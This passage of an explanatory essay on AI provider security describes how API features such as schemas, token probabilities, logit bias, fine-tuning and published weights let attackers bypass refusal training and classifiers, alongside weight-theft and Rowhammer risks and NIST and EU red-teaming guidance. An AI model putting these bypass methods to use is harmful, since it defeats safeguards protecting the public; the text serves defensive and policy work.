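The company can send the schema and the prompt to the classifier together and let the model report a refusal outside the schema. These changes add a short delay for customers and require them to write some code to handle refusals. Because a divided request may still get past the prompt classifier, the company now relies more on the answer classifier and should test it again with schemas turned on.

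#### Token probabilities

Next, the company returns the probability of each token. None of its safeguards stops working, but attackers get better feedback on failed attempts.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers not to rely on attackers' ignorance, so the company shouldn't have counted keeping probabilities secret as a strong protection. Still, it makes sense to offer them only to customers who need them and to refuse requests that combine them with logit bias, since that combination exposed part of OpenAI's models. Account records become more useful at this stage because attacks that use the probabilities usually need many similar requests.

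#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does much more damage. It may undo the model's refusal training, and the results of the company's earlier safety tests no longer apply to the customer's model. Both classifiers can fail if the customer teaches the model a cipher. Data filtering still offers some protection, unless the customer's training file supplies enough of the missing information.

The company now needs controls it didn't need before, such as audits of fine-tuning jobs, tests of each new model and checks on who its customers are. It also has to test features in combination, because attacks can reinforce each other, as the schema attack and a jailbreak did on the model protected by Circuit Breakers. Three features that can each be on or off give eight configurations, and ten give 1,024. The company could reduce the number by turning off some decoding options for fine-tuned models.

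#### Published weights

Finally, the company publishes the weights. The classifiers, account records, audits and API restrictions no longer apply to anyone who downloads them. Refusal training still has an effect, but only until someone removes it. Only the data filtering offers much lasting protection, and a user can get around it by putting the missing information in the prompt.

The company's own service also becomes easier to attack if it runs the same model. An attacker can practise on a private copy, where nobody records the failures, and then send only the most promising prompts to the API.

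The company could have reversed any of its earlier decisions by changing the API, though it couldn't take back information customers had already extracted. However, it can't recall the weights once it has published them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, suggests offering a model through an API first to learn about its effects before deciding whether to publish the weights.

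### Beneath the weights

A provider that keeps its weights private assumes that nobody will steal them. NIST distinguishes unauthorized access, such as a break-in, from unauthorized use, which is the misuse of legitimate access. Most attacks through an API are unauthorized use, but a break-in that exposes the weights can make every safeguard at the API irrelevant. NIST's draft therefore advises developers not to build a model that relies on secrecy unless they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

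Its recommendations include limiting which employees can reach the weights, requiring two people to approve access, and preventing anyone from moving large amounts of data out. The size of the weights makes such transfers easier to stop. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, is a terabyte. Copying it takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but almost 12 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the provider much longer to notice.

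The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in an online edition, lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption and restricted entry to data centers. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the code also recommends confidential computing where appropriate. Confidential computing uses special hardware to isolate the data during use, even from other software on the same machine, and to prove which program is running.

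The code asks companies to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These security duties end when a company publishes a model's weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

An attacker might also alter the weights without stealing them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb a neighboring row and flip a bit there, a technique known as Rowhammer. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping just the first bit of the exponent changes a weight from 0.5 to 32,768.

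A random bit flip in a model's weights is more likely to have no noticeable effect or to spoil the model's answers than to remove its refusals, so an attacker would need to flip particular bits. The attacker would usually also have to run code on the same hardware, so this is mainly a concern on shared machines. Error-correcting memory repairs many single-bit errors. A provider can also compare a fingerprint of the weights with the original, but a check made only when the model loads won't detect later changes. The MIT network had a similar gap because its checks didn't cover data inside the gateway.

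### What official guidance asks providers to test

In the January 2025 second public draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST recommends that red teams, who test a system by attacking it, consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the model's code and weights. It also recommends that they find the least access they need to succeed, which shows where more protection would help. Guarding the weights more closely won't solve the problem if a team can get dangerous help with an ordinary API account, but protecting them from theft becomes much more important if the team can succeed only with the weights.

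The draft also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside a finished product. If the red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access. Developers should also consider when to allow fine-tuning through an API. More recently, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), another NIST draft, set out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and classified them partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.

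The EU code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, safeguards must be robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks. Companies must consider how they release the model. Their tests should check whether anyone has bypassed or disabled a safeguard and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

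Under the code, the people who test a model should get whatever access they need, which may include its activations, its logits and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough time, and for most of the serious risks the code covers, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate. This would allow much deeper testing than an ordinary API account.

If a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, the code also requires the company to repeat the full risk assessment before offering the change to customers. A new fine-tuning service could plausibly meet this condition. It is less clear that a new schema option would, even though attackers have used schemas to get past both refusals and filters.

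A company could follow both documents in good faith and still miss a gap like this. "API access" can mean anything from a plain message box to detailed control over decoding, so a test at that level is informative only if the red team has every option customers have.

### The case against closing interfaces

Researchers discovered many of these weaknesses with the same access that attackers would use. Carlini and colleagues needed logit bias, and Qi and colleagues needed a fine-tuning service. If providers close these interfaces, outsiders will have a harder time finding flaws, which may remain in the models. Customers will also lose tools they have built products around.

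Restrictions may achieve little if similar models are available elsewhere. SIIA quotes a US government report that warns against "unduly stricter" restrictions on open-weight models than on comparable systems. The same reasoning applies to hosted models, since a customer who loses a feature may move to an open-weight model with no filters. But it can also justify restricting a hosted model that is much more capable than anything people can download.

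Providers can reduce the harm to research by giving some people more access than others. NIST's draft recommends a safe harbor policy, in which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. It also suggests offering vetted researchers models with fewer safeguards. The EU code protects independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

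Vetted access works well for established research groups but less well for everyone else. A student without a well-known employer may not pass the vetting, and a company that chooses who may study its models can exclude its harshest critics. People who are refused access can study open-weight models instead, but that research can't reveal a flaw in a particular company's API.

Providers should therefore look for a narrow repair before they remove a feature. Chen and Gong, for example, stopped information from leaking through rounding by changing the order of two steps in the calculation, so customers could keep using logit bias.
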